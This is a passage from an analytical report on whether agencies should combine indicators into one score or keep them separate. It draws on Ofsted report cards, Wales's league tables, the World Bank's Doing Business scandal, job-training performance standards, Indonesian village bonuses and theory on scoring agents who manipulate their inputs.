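For the following year, inspectors kept the four area grades and left out the overall one. Chantler-Hicks, in *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched*, reports more good and outstanding grades for behaviour, personal development and leadership. This rise alone doesn't show whether schools improved, Ofsted inspected a stronger group of schools, or inspectors felt freer to praise one area once the praise no longer had to fit an overall verdict.

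### Report cards

On 10 November 2025 Ofsted replaced the old system with report cards. Inspectors now grade six core areas, plus early years and post-16 teaching where a school has them. The five grades are urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional. The card shows separately whether the school meets its safeguarding duties.

Teachers' representatives accepted the separate areas more readily than the five-point scale. ASCL (2025), the union for school and college leaders, supported report cards in principle but argued that grades above the expected one would imply that meeting the standard was not good enough. It also doubted that inspectors could make such fine distinctions reliably. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that nine in ten of the 708 respondents to a rival consultation run by two former senior inspectors rejected the scale. People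 who answer a protest survey are unlikely to be typical, so the figure is better evidence of agreement among critics than of opinion in schools.

Parents were more favourable. In a YouGov poll of 1,090 parents that Ofsted (2025) commissioned, 78% agreed that the cards would be useful, and the same share thought they would make schools easy to compare. Two-thirds wanted Ofsted to keep grading on a scale, and 10% were opposed. Parents were responding to a proposal, and none had yet used a real card to choose a school.

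Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026) covers the first 921 full inspections, up to the end of March 2026.

| Core area | Below expected standard | Expected standard | Strong or exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| Curriculum and teaching | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| Achievement | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Attendance and behaviour | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Personal development and wellbeing | 5% | 53% | 42% |
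| Leadership and governance | 15% | 61% | 24% |

These schools were not typical. All 125 that Ofsted inspected in November had volunteered, but 18% of the 921 had done badly at their previous full inspection, about twice the share among all schools.

On the cards, 73% of schools received a mixture of grades that an overall grade would have merged. In the previous year, 61% received the same grade in all four areas, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* for 2024–25, so 39% had a mixture. But a mixture is more likely with six areas and five grades than with four of each, even if inspectors see no more than before.

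Tes' *Revealed* (2026) is much less encouraging, reporting that only 5% of schools had both strengths and weaknesses on their report cards. Ministers had promised "nuanced and granular" insight. Both findings could be true if Tes counted only schools with at least one grade above the expected standard and at least one below it. Most schools with mixed grades would then have neighbouring ones, such as expected and strong.

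If the six grades were unrelated, the percentages in the table imply that about 57% of schools would have at least one grade above the expected standard and one below it. The actual figure is 5%, so the grades rise and fall together strongly. This may be because well-run schools tend to be good at most things, or because inspectors form a general impression in the first few hours that influences every grade. In the second case, the six grades would all reflect one judgement. Comparing the attendance and achievement grades with attendance records and exam results, which inspectors don't produce, would help distinguish the two explanations.

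Ofsted's separate grades show where schools with more disadvantaged pupils do worse, which an overall grade would not have shown. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, reports on more than 3,000 inspections in the first academic year. These schools were more likely to be marked down for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. The separate grades also show regional gaps in leadership and achievement. According to Greensheets' *‘Enough is enough’ says Oliver, as Ofsted annual report published* (2026), inspectors judged 51% of London schools strong or exceptional for leadership, compared with 20% elsewhere. In the North West, 41% of secondary schools fell below the expected standard for achievement, more than three times the London rate. The figures don't show how much of this reflects the schools and how much reflects their pupils'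 circumstances.

### Separate grades with the old stakes

The report cards removed the overall grade but kept serious consequences for each area. A school with "urgent improvement" in any area goes into a category of concern, as did 4% of the first 921. A school with "needs attention" in any area gets a return visit. On achievement alone, 30% of schools were below the standard, so at least that many faced a return visit.

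Strong results in other areas can no longer offset a weak one. But a headteacher now has to stay above six thresholds instead of one. The University of Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards*, a critique of the draft design, reported that school leaders feared having more areas in which they could fail. It argued that the cards could help schools improve if the government stopped tying punishment to the results.

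The first year suggests that the fear was reasonable. Tes' *Ofsted report card inspections are 'brutal', say governors* (October 2026) described a survey by the National Governance Association, which represents school governors. Members reported leadership teams "breaking down" under the pressure. Surveys of this kind attract people with complaints, and they don't measure whether distress is higher or lower than under the one-word grades. But the responses do show that distress, the main argument against those grades, continued after they were dropped.

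On a return visit, inspectors can now raise a school's grade for a single area without inspecting the whole school again. This may ease the pressure over time, because a school can fix one weakness and have that recognised. None of these visits had taken place by the end of March 2026.

Ofsted is already revising the system. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, wants inspectors to give more recognition to a school's circumstances and to inclusion. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* that the chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, expected some changes soon and others in September 2027. In April 2026 Ofsted also removed the overall judgement from inspections of local authority children's services, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*.

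It is unknown whether schools game report cards less than they gamed one-word grades. Inspectors award the grades, so a school cannot change its own grade the way a caseworker can change a 1 to a 2. But under either system, a school can make itself look better than usual for an inspection.

### Outsiders put the total back

A parent choosing among five schools now has at least 30 grades to compare, and websites have begun summarising them to make this quicker. Find Great Schools' *Ofsted's New Report Cards* explains that the site condenses each school's area grades into one label, such as "Ofsted: Strong". When users sort schools by inspection result, a school with that label appears between the old "outstanding" and the old "good". The site also includes safeguarding in a separate overall score of its own.

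School Atlas, another comparison site, treats "strong standard" as roughly equal to the old "good" and gives "expected standard" no equivalent, though it notes Ofsted's warning that the grades don't match one for one. A school graded "strong standard" therefore ranks above a "good" school on one site and roughly level with it on the other.

Ofsted also needed a substitute for the overall grade when it estimated how many schools were doing poorly in August 2025. For schools that no longer had an overall grade, its statisticians used the quality of education grade and disclosed this in a footnote. This was a sensible choice for a national estimate, but it shows how soon a service can need a single figure again after dropping it.

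These examples show that outsiders rebuild totals, but they don't show that many parents rely on them. An unofficial total does less harm than an official one in one respect, because the government does not reinspect schools based on a website's label. But Ofsted now has no say in the weights, and a school that drops in a site's ranking has no right of appeal. An inspectorate that withholds a total can't stop others from computing one, and it makes the calculation easy if it publishes the parts in a common format.

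### When Wales stopped publishing league tables

Wales took a more drastic step in 2001, when its government stopped publishing tables of secondary schools' exam results. England continued to publish them. Pupils in both countries still took GCSEs, the exams at age 16, and the two school systems had been very similar until then. In 2013 the economists Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared the two countries in *A natural experiment in school accountability*.

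The economists compared how Welsh and English pupils' progress changed after 2001. For example, if results for similar pupils rose by four grades in England and two in Wales, and both countries would otherwise have improved equally, then ending the tables left Welsh results two grades lower than they would have been. They checked the assumption of equal improvement against the years before the change.

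The economists found that Welsh schools became markedly less effective after the change. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 1.92 GCSE grades per pupil per year, or about one grade in each of two subjects. The loss fell entirely on pupils at schools outside the top quarter of the old tables. The economists found no consistent reduction in the sorting of pupils between schools by ability or family background, which some had hoped the change would bring.

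This is strong evidence that published comparison affects schools, and it agrees with the earlier comparison of hospital waiting times in England and Wales. An important weakness is that the researchers measured success by exam results, which the English tables also ranked. Some of the English advantage could therefore come from drilling for the exam or from steering pupils towards qualifications that counted heavily. The study can't show how much pupils lost in subjects or skills that no table covered.

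The Welsh result is also evidence about publishing nothing, not about publishing several measures side by side. English report cards still let anyone compare schools area by area, so it gives no reason to expect English results to fall. In 2011 the Welsh government began comparing schools again, sorting secondary schools into five bands using several combined measures.

### The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking

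From the mid-2000s, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked economies each year by how easily a local company could operate. The last edition covered 190 economies. The report scored each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting electricity and paying taxes, and averaged the ten scores with equal weights to get a composite.

Governments cared a great deal about their rank. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Many of the reforms behind such rises were real, but the ranking mostly covered the formal rules for an imaginary standard company in a country's largest city. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett found that the time three official procedures should take, according to *Doing Business*, was a poor guide to the time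 firms reported in surveys. A government could therefore climb the ranking by changing rules on paper, without making much difference to most businesses.

The scandal that ended the World Bank's Doing Business report involved the people who compiled it. In August 2020 the bank paused publication because of irregularities in the data. Its review that December found errors in four countries' figures. With corrected data, China fell from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia fell from 62nd to 63rd, Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th and the United Arab Emirates stayed 16th.

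The bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report of September 2021 described pressure from senior leaders to improve China's position while the bank was asking its members to agree to a capital increase. Staff first looked for changes to the method that would help, such as counting Hong Kong's results towards China's. They then altered data on three topics: starting a business, legal rights in obtaining credit, and paying taxes. WilmerHale attributed part of the pressure to Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive and by 2021 head of the International Monetary Fund. Georgieva rejected the findings, and the fund's board reviewed them and declared its confidence in her. The bank closed *Doing Business* the month the report appeared.

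Like the assessor in the invented case, staff changed the points that were easiest to change. A small change was enough because countries next to each other in the ranking had almost the same score. The people with the most to gain were negotiating over China's overall rank, but the single total was only one condition for the manipulation. The bank also depended on the governments it ranked, and its leaders could reach the staff who held the data.

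### Business Ready

The replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, including business entry, labour, taxation and market competition. It also scores each one on three pillars: the regulatory framework (the rules themselves), public services that help firms follow the rules, and operational efficiency (how things work in practice). The bank publishes no overall score or rank.

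The pillars address the old gap between rules and practice. A government that rewrites its company law but leaves its registry office understaffed should gain on the regulatory framework pillar but not on efficiency. Much of the efficiency pillar comes from surveys of firms, and neither the government nor the bank's leaders can easily change the firms' answers.

At the same time, the bank began publishing the detailed data and scoring rules so that outsiders can recompute the results, and it tightened the controls on who may alter data. If *Business Ready* avoids a scandal like the last one, then, as with 7ei, nobody will be able to say how much dropping the total contributed. The stakes may also be lower for now because a new index covering 50 economies carries less prestige than an established one covering 190.

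Governments still compete, because each pillar still puts economies in order. The first edition sorted economies into five groups on every pillar, and Rwanda had the third-highest score for operational efficiency. A government can now advertise its best pillar and ignore the others, which the old ranking did not allow. All three pillars use the same scale, so a newspaper or ministry can produce an overall ranking by averaging the three scores. With equal weights, this would be the same method that *Doing Business* used for its ten topics.

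## What several separate indicators cost

The World Bank can publish three pillar scores for an economy and leave readers to weigh them, but an agency deciding whether to support a family has to answer yes or no. It therefore needs a rule for turning separate ratings into a decision, and choosing that rule matters as much as deciding to drop the total.

### Three rules for the same child

In the invented case, the child's true ratings were 3 for safety, 4 for behaviour and 3 for health. Adding a false point took the assessor 5 units of effort and risk in safety, 1 in behaviour and 3 in health. The table compares the earlier rule, a total of at least 14, with two rules that never add the ratings together.

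| Rule | Easiest false record | Units it takes | Honest family rated 9, 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 14 | 3, 8, 3 | 4 | Gets support |
| At least 5 in every domain | 5, 5, 5 | 17 | Refused |
| At least 6 in any one domain | 3, 6, 3 | 2 | Gets support |

If the agency requires at least 5 in every domain, the assessor has to add two false points in safety (10 units), two in health (6) and one in behaviour (1). But the agency then refuses the family rated 9, 4 and 4, whose child is in grave danger at home. If a 6 in any one domain is enough, that family gets support, but the record is even easier to falsify than it was with the total. Under this rule, the agency also refuses a family rated 5 in every domain, a total of 15.

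Much of the difference between the rules comes from how strict they are. Three ratings from 0 to 10 can combine in 1,331 ways. Of these, 801 reach a total of 14, 216 have at least 5 in every domain, and 1,115 have at least 6 in any one domain. If the agency raised the required total to 21, 220 combinations would pass, about as many as under the minimum of 5 in every domain. Reaching 21 would take at least 21 units, by adding six false points in behaviour and five in health, compared with 17 for the separate minimums. Requiring an 8 in any one domain would let through 819 combinations, about as many as the total of 14, and either rule can be met with 4 units of falsification.

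These matches are rough because real families do not fall evenly across the combinations. In this example, though, splitting the total does little to deter the assessor when the rules are equally strict. It mainly changes which ratings the assessor falsifies. With a total of 21, the assessor leaves the safety rating alone, while the separate minimums give the assessor a reason to change all three.

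Separate ratings let the agency write a rule that a plain total does not allow. It could keep the minimum of 5 in every domain but also accept a 9 in safety or health as enough by itself. The family rated 9, 4 and 4 would then get support, and falsifying the record would still take at least 17 units, because reaching 9 would take 30 units in safety and 18 in health. If the agency extended the exception to behaviour, using it would take the assessor only 5 units. The agency therefore has to choose between giving assessors an easy way round the rule and refusing children whose only severe problem is their behaviour, which is the hardest need to verify.

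Minimums also make families more likely to fail because of honest mistakes. Suppose a family deserves a 5 in each of three domains, and an honest assessor has a one-in-five chance of rating each domain one point too low. If the family needs a 5 in every domain, it fails 49% of the time. If it needs a total of 14, one such mistake doesn't change the result, and it fails only 10% of the time.

### When the official takes bribes

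The hypothetical assessor wants to help the family, but some officials want money. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues, 2013) studies how a government should design a proxy means test, the kind of poverty formula Colombia used, when the official who applies it may be corrupt.

They accept that adding poverty indicators to a questionnaire can improve the estimate of who is poor. But an official hands out the benefit, and a corrupt official will follow the formula only as far as somebody can enforce it. Adding indicators may make enforcement harder. If it does, the government has to weigh accuracy on paper against ease of enforcement, and a more accurate formula can produce a worse distribution of benefits.

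In an invented example, a village has 40 poor families and 60 better-off ones, and the government has 42 benefit cards to give out. Under a simple rule, every family without land gets a card. This covers 30 poor families and 12 better-off ones, so 71% of the cards go to the poor. Everyone in the village knows who owns land, so the official doesn't dare break the rule. A formula with ten indicators would do better if followed, picking 36 poor families and 6 better-off ones, or 86% poor. But neighbours and inspectors can't tell by looking who qualifies under the formula, so the official sells half the cards, and only 4 of the 21 buyers are poor. The other 21 cards follow the formula and reach 18 poor families. That means 22 of the 42 cards go to the poor, or 52%. With the same mix of buyers, the formula does worse than the simple rule if the official sells more than nine cards.

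Niehaus and colleagues collected data on rule-breaking and bribes in the southern Indian state of Karnataka, where families need a Below Poverty Line card to get subsidised food and other help. The rules had some influence, since households that were less eligible were less likely to hold a card and paid larger bribes to get one. But *Targeting with Agents* describes both effects as weak, and violations were widespread. The economists also found little sign that officials who broke the rules favoured families who were poor by some unofficial standard. As a result, the cards went to poor families much less reliably than the rules required.

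The study is good evidence that what officials do can differ greatly from a poverty formula on paper. It is weaker evidence for the trade-off itself, because it tested conditions the trade-off requires but did not compare a district using a short list of indicators with one using a long list. It therefore doesn't show that Karnataka would have reached more poor people with fewer indicators.

A state survey in Karnataka still found 2,262,482 ineligible cardholders in August 2024, according to The Week's *Karnataka identifies 22.63 lakh ineligible BPL cardholders opposition protests* (2024). A card could bring 10 kg of grain a month for each family member and, for women who head a household, 2,000 rupees a month. Joshi reported in December 2025 that a state minister was shocked to find that 73% to 75% of the population held cards, although Karnataka had the highest income per person in India.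 The minister blamed governments that had added people without checking them. Neither figure shows how many cardholders bribed an official, lied, or qualified honestly and later became better off.

The trade-off in *Targeting with Agents* depends on the number of indicators, whether or not anyone adds them up. Separate conditions may be easier to enforce than a weighted sum. If a rule excludes any family that owns a tractor, an inspector who finds one has proved that the official broke the rule. Under a weighted sum, finding the tractor proves only that one answer was wrong, and the family might still qualify on the others. An agency with corruptible staff has good reason to use a few conditions that outsiders can check, and a long dashboard loses that advantage.

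### Job-training centres with many targets

Two programmes have tied money to a set of indicators and produced enough data for researchers to study the effects. One ran in the United States under the Job Training Partnership Act, which the Workforce Investment Act later replaced. Local centres trained poor and unemployed people, and states gave extra money to centres that performed well. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke examined the scheme in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

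In 1987 the federal labour department required states to judge every centre on seven measures, including the share of trainees in work when they left, their average wage and the cost per job obtained. In the next two years states had to pick at least eight measures from a list of 12. Each measure had its own standard, which the department adjusted for local unemployment and the kinds of people the centre enrolled. In 1987 the average award was worth 7% of a centre's training budget and the largest was worth 57%.

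States chose their own rules for combining the results. Indiana gave nothing to a centre that missed any standard, Minnesota asked centres to meet five of the seven, and Iowa paid for each standard separately. The department set each standard at a level it expected about 75% of centres to meet, except the wage standard (50%) and the cost standards (90%). If a centre's results on the seven measures were unrelated, about 13% of centres would meet all of them and about 78% would meet at least five. Real results are related, so the gap was probably smaller, but the same seven standards could still make an award rare in one state and common in another. Courty and Marschke expected Indiana's kind of rule to stop centres from specialising in a few measures, but thought it might also discourage centres from trying at all.

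Centres raised their employment rates without improving their training by choosing when trainees officially left the programme. The rate counted people who were in work on their exit date, which a centre could set up to 90 days after training ended. Centres did best by recording the exit of trainees with jobs at once and waiting for the others, who might find work in the meantime. Using records from a large national experiment with the programme, Courty and Marschke found that the choice of exit dates raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

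The end of the programme year in June gave centres a second opportunity. Suppose the standard is 60%, and a centre has recorded 200 exits, 126 of them into work, which puts it at 63%. It also has 20 people who have finished training and have no job. It can record ten of them now, which lowers its rate to exactly 60%, and hold the other ten until July. A centre with 140 people in work can record all 20 and remain at 64%. A centre with only 100 in work has missed the award anyway, so it also does best to record all 20 now and keep them out of next year's figures. The records fitted this pattern, since late in the year centres recorded the exits of jobless trainees sooner if they were doing either very well or badly against the standard.

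The wage measure complicated the calculation but did not stop it. Centres appear to have held back some trainees who already had jobs, hoping they would move to better-paid ones. This was risky, since about a quarter of the trainees who had a job when they left the programme no longer had that job three months later.

Several measures gave little protection against gaming here because most of them depended on the same exit date, which the centre chose. Separate indicators make gaming harder only if changing each one requires a different action.

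The timing probably harmed trainees as well as the statistics. Earnings rose less at centres that did more of it. People trained in June also gained less than others, and centres were more likely to cut courses short that month. Courty and Marschke infer that staff spent time on records that they could have spent on training. Badly run centres might both game more and train worse, which would explain the difference between centres, but the June results are harder to explain that way.

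Changing one measure also altered the effect of the others. In the early 1990s the department replaced measures taken on the exit date with checks three months later, an option it had first offered states in 1988. It also dropped the cost measure, which officials blamed for short, cheap courses. Marschke found that the later check encouraged more intensive training, which raised earnings. But dropping the cost measure led centres to offer more classroom vocational courses, which raised earnings least of the main types of training, and this offset the gain.

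Courty and Marschke recommend finer or additional measures when staff neglect something the existing measures leave out. They do not recommend this for gaming, which they think organisations should simply eliminate. Adding a separate indicator may draw attention back to a neglected task, but it also gives staff another figure to manipulate.

More recently, Koning and Heinrich (2013) found a similar pattern in job programmes whose contracts moved from partial to full payment by results. Providers picked easier clients and gamed in other ways, but this had little effect on programme outcomes. Full payment seemed to increase job placements for the most employable people, but not how long the jobs lasted.

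### Twelve indicators in Indonesian villages

The other programme produced far less gaming. In 2007 Indonesia began giving villages yearly grants, averaging about $10,000, to improve the health and schooling of mothers and children. Olken, Onishi and Wong (2014), in *Should Aid Reward Performance?*, tested what happened when part of the money depended on results. A lottery divided 264 subdistricts, each with about 12 villages, into three groups. One received the grants with a bonus scheme, one the same grants without it, and one no grants.

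The programme tracked 12 indicators, eight for health and four for education. In the bonus areas, 20% of each subdistrict's money went to villages according to their previous year's results. A village earned 100 points for each birth attended by a trained professional, 12 for each of up to four prenatal visits and 25 for each child enrolled in primary school. Points counted only above 70% of the level the programme predicted for the village. Nearly every village was already past that threshold, so each extra vaccination or school enrolment earned a little more money. Villages competed only with others in the same subdistrict.

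The experiment combined the points into one weighted total, so it did not test separate indicators in the strict sense. It compared villages where a dozen indicators determined bonuses with villages where the same indicators were tracked without bonuses. Staff monitored both groups in the same way and calculated points for both. To measure the results, interviewers not involved in the bonuses visited about 12,000 households before the programme and again 18 and 30 months after it started. The table shows the bonus's effect on some of the outcomes.

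| Outcome | Level before the programme | Effect of the bonus at 18 months | Effect at 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prenatal visits per pregnancy | 7.5 | +0.61 | +0.18 |
| Weight checks per child in three months | 2.1 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Malnourished children under three | 16.8% | −2.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Children aged 7 to 12 in school | 94.8% | −0.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Deaths in the first 28 days, per 1,000 births | 13 | 0 | +14 |

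Of these differences, only the early rise in prenatal visits and the later rise in newborn deaths remain statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Across all eight health indicators, the bonus produced a small average gain at 18 months, nearly twice as large in the areas with the worst services. By 30 months the villages without a bonus had caught up. The bonus had no effect on the education indicators at any point.

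Villages with a bonus spent less of their grant on school supplies and more on health, yet families there were no less likely to receive uniforms. Midwives there worked about three more hours over three days. These changes were mostly for the better, but the bonus mainly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

The most worrying result is for newborn deaths. At 30 months, deaths had fallen by about eight per 1,000 births in the villages with plain grants but not in the bonus villages. Midwives there may have done more of the counted visits and given less attention to unmeasured aspects of care, like the teacher in the earlier example. Or better care early in pregnancy may have allowed some fragile pregnancies to reach birth that would otherwise have ended in miscarriage. Babies in the bonus villages were born about 0.4 weeks earlier on average, which fits the second explanation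 but does not prove it. The researchers found no decline in the quality of prenatal care as far as they could measure it. The estimate also rests on only 14 deaths in the bonus group, so it is more a reason to watch for harm than proof of it.

Olken and colleagues checked for false records by comparing vaccination cards with the scar that the tuberculosis vaccine leaves on a child's arm, school registers with surprise visits to classrooms, and the programme's figures with their own household survey. At 18 months, recorded vaccinations without a scar were slightly more common in the bonus villages, but the difference had disappeared a year later. Before the programme, school registers had shown about 96% attendance, while visitors found about 87% of pupils present. The bonus did not widen that gap. Relative to the household survey, the programme's own figures were, if anything, lower in the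 bonus villages, whereas inflated records would have made them higher.

### Why the two programmes turned out differently

The stakes were higher in Indonesia, where a fifth of the money was at stake, than in the American programme, where the average award was 7%, so their size does not explain the contrast. The way the reward was structured may explain it better. American centres in many states won or lost money at a cut-off, so whether one jobless trainee was counted before or after the end of June could matter a great deal. An Indonesian village earned about the same for each additional vaccination whatever its total, so it had no cut-off to aim for.

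Control of the records also differed. The American centre that wanted the award chose the exit dates. In Indonesia, programme workers collected figures from midwives, health volunteers and school registers, and the bonus went into the village's next grant, not to the people who had filled in the registers. Because the 12 indicators came from several sources, nobody could raise most of them by choosing one date.

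Time may matter too. The American scheme had been running for years, while the Indonesian study ended after 30 months, and staff may need longer to learn what they can get away with. Olken and colleagues caution that stronger incentives might have caused problems that theirs did not. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each feature contributed. They show that attaching money to several indicators can go badly or fairly well, and that the cut-off, the data source and who keeps the records probably matter more than the number of indicators.

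### Time, attention and readers

Every indicator takes time to collect, and a caseworker with 20 cases and no time to interview a teacher will not collect more of them well. In poverty programmes, the agency pays for every interview out of the same budget as the benefit. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared proxy means tests with cheaper algorithms that use phone data and with asking communities who is poor. The proxy means tests were the most accurate, but the algorithms were better value when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. The paper estimates that the algorithms would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

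In an invented example, a programme has $1 million and 100,000 households to screen. Interviews cost $3 per household and get 80% of the money left to the poor. A phone method costs $0.50 per household and gets 65% to them. Interviews leave $700,000 to hand out, of which $560,000 reaches the poor. The phone method leaves $950,000, of which about $618,000 does. With a budget of $10 million, interviews get more to the poor, about $7.8 million compared with $6.5 million. The same arithmetic applies to a city deciding whether to add 20 questions to a housing assessment.

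Checking separate indicators adds to the cost. In Indonesia the bonus cost little to run, because the programme needed people to collect the figures anyway. But an inspector cannot judge school attendance from a vaccination scar, so each kind of indicator needed its own test. The programme considered photographing pupils every day or installing fingerprint readers in schools, but rejected both as too expensive and complicated. An agency that relies on ten separate indicators has to spread its checks or leave some indicators unchecked, while one that protects a single decisive score can concentrate on the few answers that matter most.

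Staff attention spreads in much the same way, usually not according to importance, so adding a target does not guarantee that anyone will work on it. Courty and Marschke describe a pilot at Jobcentre Plus, the British job agency, that paid team bonuses for five targets. The bonuses affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the quality targets, which were less precise. The Indonesian government gave its school indicators high weights because it thought they were harder to improve, but the bonus still affected only the health indicators. This was partly because the money arrived after the first school year had begun, but villages may also have chosen what was cheapest to do.

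There is less evidence on how readers cope with many figures. Too many factors may plausibly drive people to mental shortcuts, but the studies of the job-training and village programmes did not test whether officials decided better or worse with 12 numbers than with one. In Indonesia, staff made simple spreadsheets to help villagers follow the scoring, which suggests that even the people who stood to gain needed help.

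Separate ratings make cases harder to compare. A total ranks any two cases, but separate ratings do so only when one case is higher in every domain. If the domains are unrelated and ties never occur, this happens for one pair in four with three domains and one pair in 64 with seven. It happens more often when domains rise and fall together, as the English school grades did, but then separate ratings also add less to what a total would show. Separate ratings are therefore hardest to compare when they add the most information.

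### Weights that nobody publishes

An agency that keeps its indicators separate still has to choose when two children need one place. Suppose one child is rated 7 for safety, 3 for behaviour and 4 for health, and the other 4, 8 and 4. A manager who picks the first child has decided that three points of safety outweigh five of behaviour, which gives safety at least 1.67 times the weight. If the same manager picks the second child in an identical pair a week later, the weights have changed, and no document records the change. If the agency had published a formula, the family that was turned down could at least have found the weight and argued against it.

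The manager may know things that a formula leaves out, such as that the relative who endangered the first child has moved away, or that a teacher doubts the behaviour rating. But judgement favours people who argue well. When King County dropped the total and weighed housing cases in case conferences instead, the decision became harder to game with false answers, but persuasive speakers could influence it more easily.

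When an agency has to decide how much money to award, it usually ends up using weights again. Several American states began with separate standards, then needed a formula to set the size of each award. New Jersey required centres to meet the cost standards to qualify, then left cost out of the calculation and gave extra weight to how people fared three months after leaving. Indonesia published a weight for every indicator. Either set of weights could have been wrong, but people who disagreed could see which weights to object to.

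Some employers combine measures with judgement. Courty and Marschke cite a study of bonus contracts for managers at car dealerships, where firms chose measures that complemented each other, gave less weight to those that distorted effort and used discretionary bonuses to correct for what the measures missed. Discretionary bonuses work only if the person awarding them knows the manager's work and does not gain from judging it favourably. A supervisor who sees the manager every week may meet both conditions, but a committee reading summaries about people it has never met will not know their work.

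### Dashboard or index

Statisticians have long argued over whether to combine indicators, usually where no one's benefit depends on the answer. Heys (2024), in *Composite indices*, calls this "an age-old debate". Some prefer a dashboard of separate series, which leaves users to find the common signal themselves. Others prefer an index, which merges the series so that anyone can see whether things have improved, got worse or stayed the same. Critics of the index say it simplifies too much.

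Heys considers four British cases: broader measures of national income, estimates of public service productivity, the national wellbeing dashboard and an index of the population's health. Heys concludes that an index is valuable when its weights represent what society prefers or values. Prices do this tolerably well for ordinary goods. A statistician can add bread and bus fares together because what people pay for each gives some idea of how much it is worth to them. No market prices a child's sleep or safety at home, so the weights for these have to come from somewhere else.

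This test is hard to pass, and many scores tied to money might not pass it. Indonesia set its weights roughly in proportion to what each service cost to provide. That is a sensible way to pay villages for extra work, but the weights would reflect what Indonesians value only if the expensive services were also the most important ones. A survey asking residents how they would trade one service against another might produce weights closer to what they value, though it would add to the cost.

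Heys's test concerns what a number means, so an index could pass it and still be easy to manipulate. Even if everyone accepted the weights in the invented case, behaviour would still be the easiest rating to falsify. A dashboard works best for an office that doesn't have to allocate anything. Such an office can publish its series and let readers disagree about them for years, but a housing agency with one vacant flat has to choose a tenant.

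## Keeping one score and making it harder to manipulate

A housing agency with one vacant flat could also keep its total score and fix the score's flaws. On this view, the problem comes from how services weight, check and use a score, and a better-designed total would serve them better than a page of separate ratings.

### Less weight on answers that are easy to bend

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) works out much of the theory, using credit scores as its main example. A borrower can spread spending over several cards to look less financially stretched without becoming more likely to repay. In the model, each person can push up several indicators with effort, and the effort required differs from person to person. A scorer adds up the indicators with fixed weights, and a decision-maker who wants to judge the person accurately acts on the total.

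Inflated ratings don't make a score less accurate if every assessor inflates them equally. An agency that knows every assessor adds two points to behaviour can subtract two from every rating. But if one assessor adds four points and another adds one, the agency cannot tell a calmer child rated by the first from a more troubled child rated by the second.

Lowering an indicator's weight helps because people distort an answer less when it counts for less. If the agency halves the weight on behaviour, the two assessors in the model add 2 points and 0.5 points to the behaviour score, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. At half weight, that gap moves the total by only 0.75 points, a quarter of the original false difference, while a real difference between two children still has half its original effect. Ball proves that the most accurate total therefore puts less weight on some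 indicators than the recorded data would justify, and more on others so that the score stays right on average.

This makes it harder for children whose main trouble is their behaviour to qualify. In the earlier invented case, the child's true ratings were 3 for safety, 4 for behaviour and 3 for health, and four false behaviour points lifted the total to the cut-off of 14. Suppose the agency halves the weight on behaviour and lowers the cut-off to 12 to keep the test about as strict. The true total is now 8. Ratings stop at 10, so the assessor can add at most six false behaviour points, which take 6 units of effort and lift the total only to 11. The last point has to come from health, where it takes 3 units. The falsification now takes 9 units instead of 4, more than the 4.5 that success is worth. But a child who truly rates 3, 10 and 3 used to qualify with 16 and now falls short with 11.

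### Why seeing less can help

Ball also finds, more surprisingly, that a decision-maker may do better seeing only the total. Suppose a manager promises to give the behaviour rating little weight. If assessors believe this, they distort the rating less, and it becomes more reliable. But a manager who can see the rating then has reason to give it more weight than promised. Assessors expect this, so they keep distorting it. A manager who sees only the total cannot give the behaviour rating extra weight, so assessors can believe the promise.

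Showing the decision-maker only the total may slightly improve accuracy, but the gain may be small. Ball's running example has two equally informative indicators, and people's ability to manipulate the second varies twice as much as their ability to manipulate the first. Without manipulation, the two indicators would leave 33.3% of the variation in true quality unexplained. With manipulation, 37.7% is unexplained when the decision-maker sees both indicators and 37.6% when they see only the total. Even if the ability to manipulate the second indicator varied ten times as much, hiding the indicators would reduce the unexplained share by less than half a percentage point.

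A decision-maker who can commit to a fixed rule does better still, at 37.5% in the same example, and then gains nothing from seeing only the total. A state that writes its payment formula into its rules has already made that commitment, so Ball's case for showing only the total applies mainly where officials use a score at their discretion, as King County's case conferences did.

Some of the model's other assumptions fit social services poorly. One is that the decision changes smoothly with the score, which is roughly true of a foster payment but not of a cut-off or a queue. Another is that people's ability to distort their answers is unrelated to their real condition, yet some of the sickest homeless people in King County were the worst at presenting their needs. The model also has a scorer who knows how widely that ability varies, which few agencies have measured, and a decision-maker who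 cares only about accuracy. In practice, a manager who is afraid of losing a foster home may want a score that keeps the parents happy.

Hiding the indicators also stops the manager from spotting a sudden jump in one rating and checking it with an outsider such as a teacher. An agency could keep the advantages of both hiding the ratings and checking them by giving the decision-maker only the total and giving the separate ratings to an auditor who makes no decisions.

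### A test with phones in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a similar idea in practice. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets small loans, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limits. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and had them run an app that logged phone activity such as calls, texts and battery use. They could not legally lend money, so they paid people according to what the app guessed about them.

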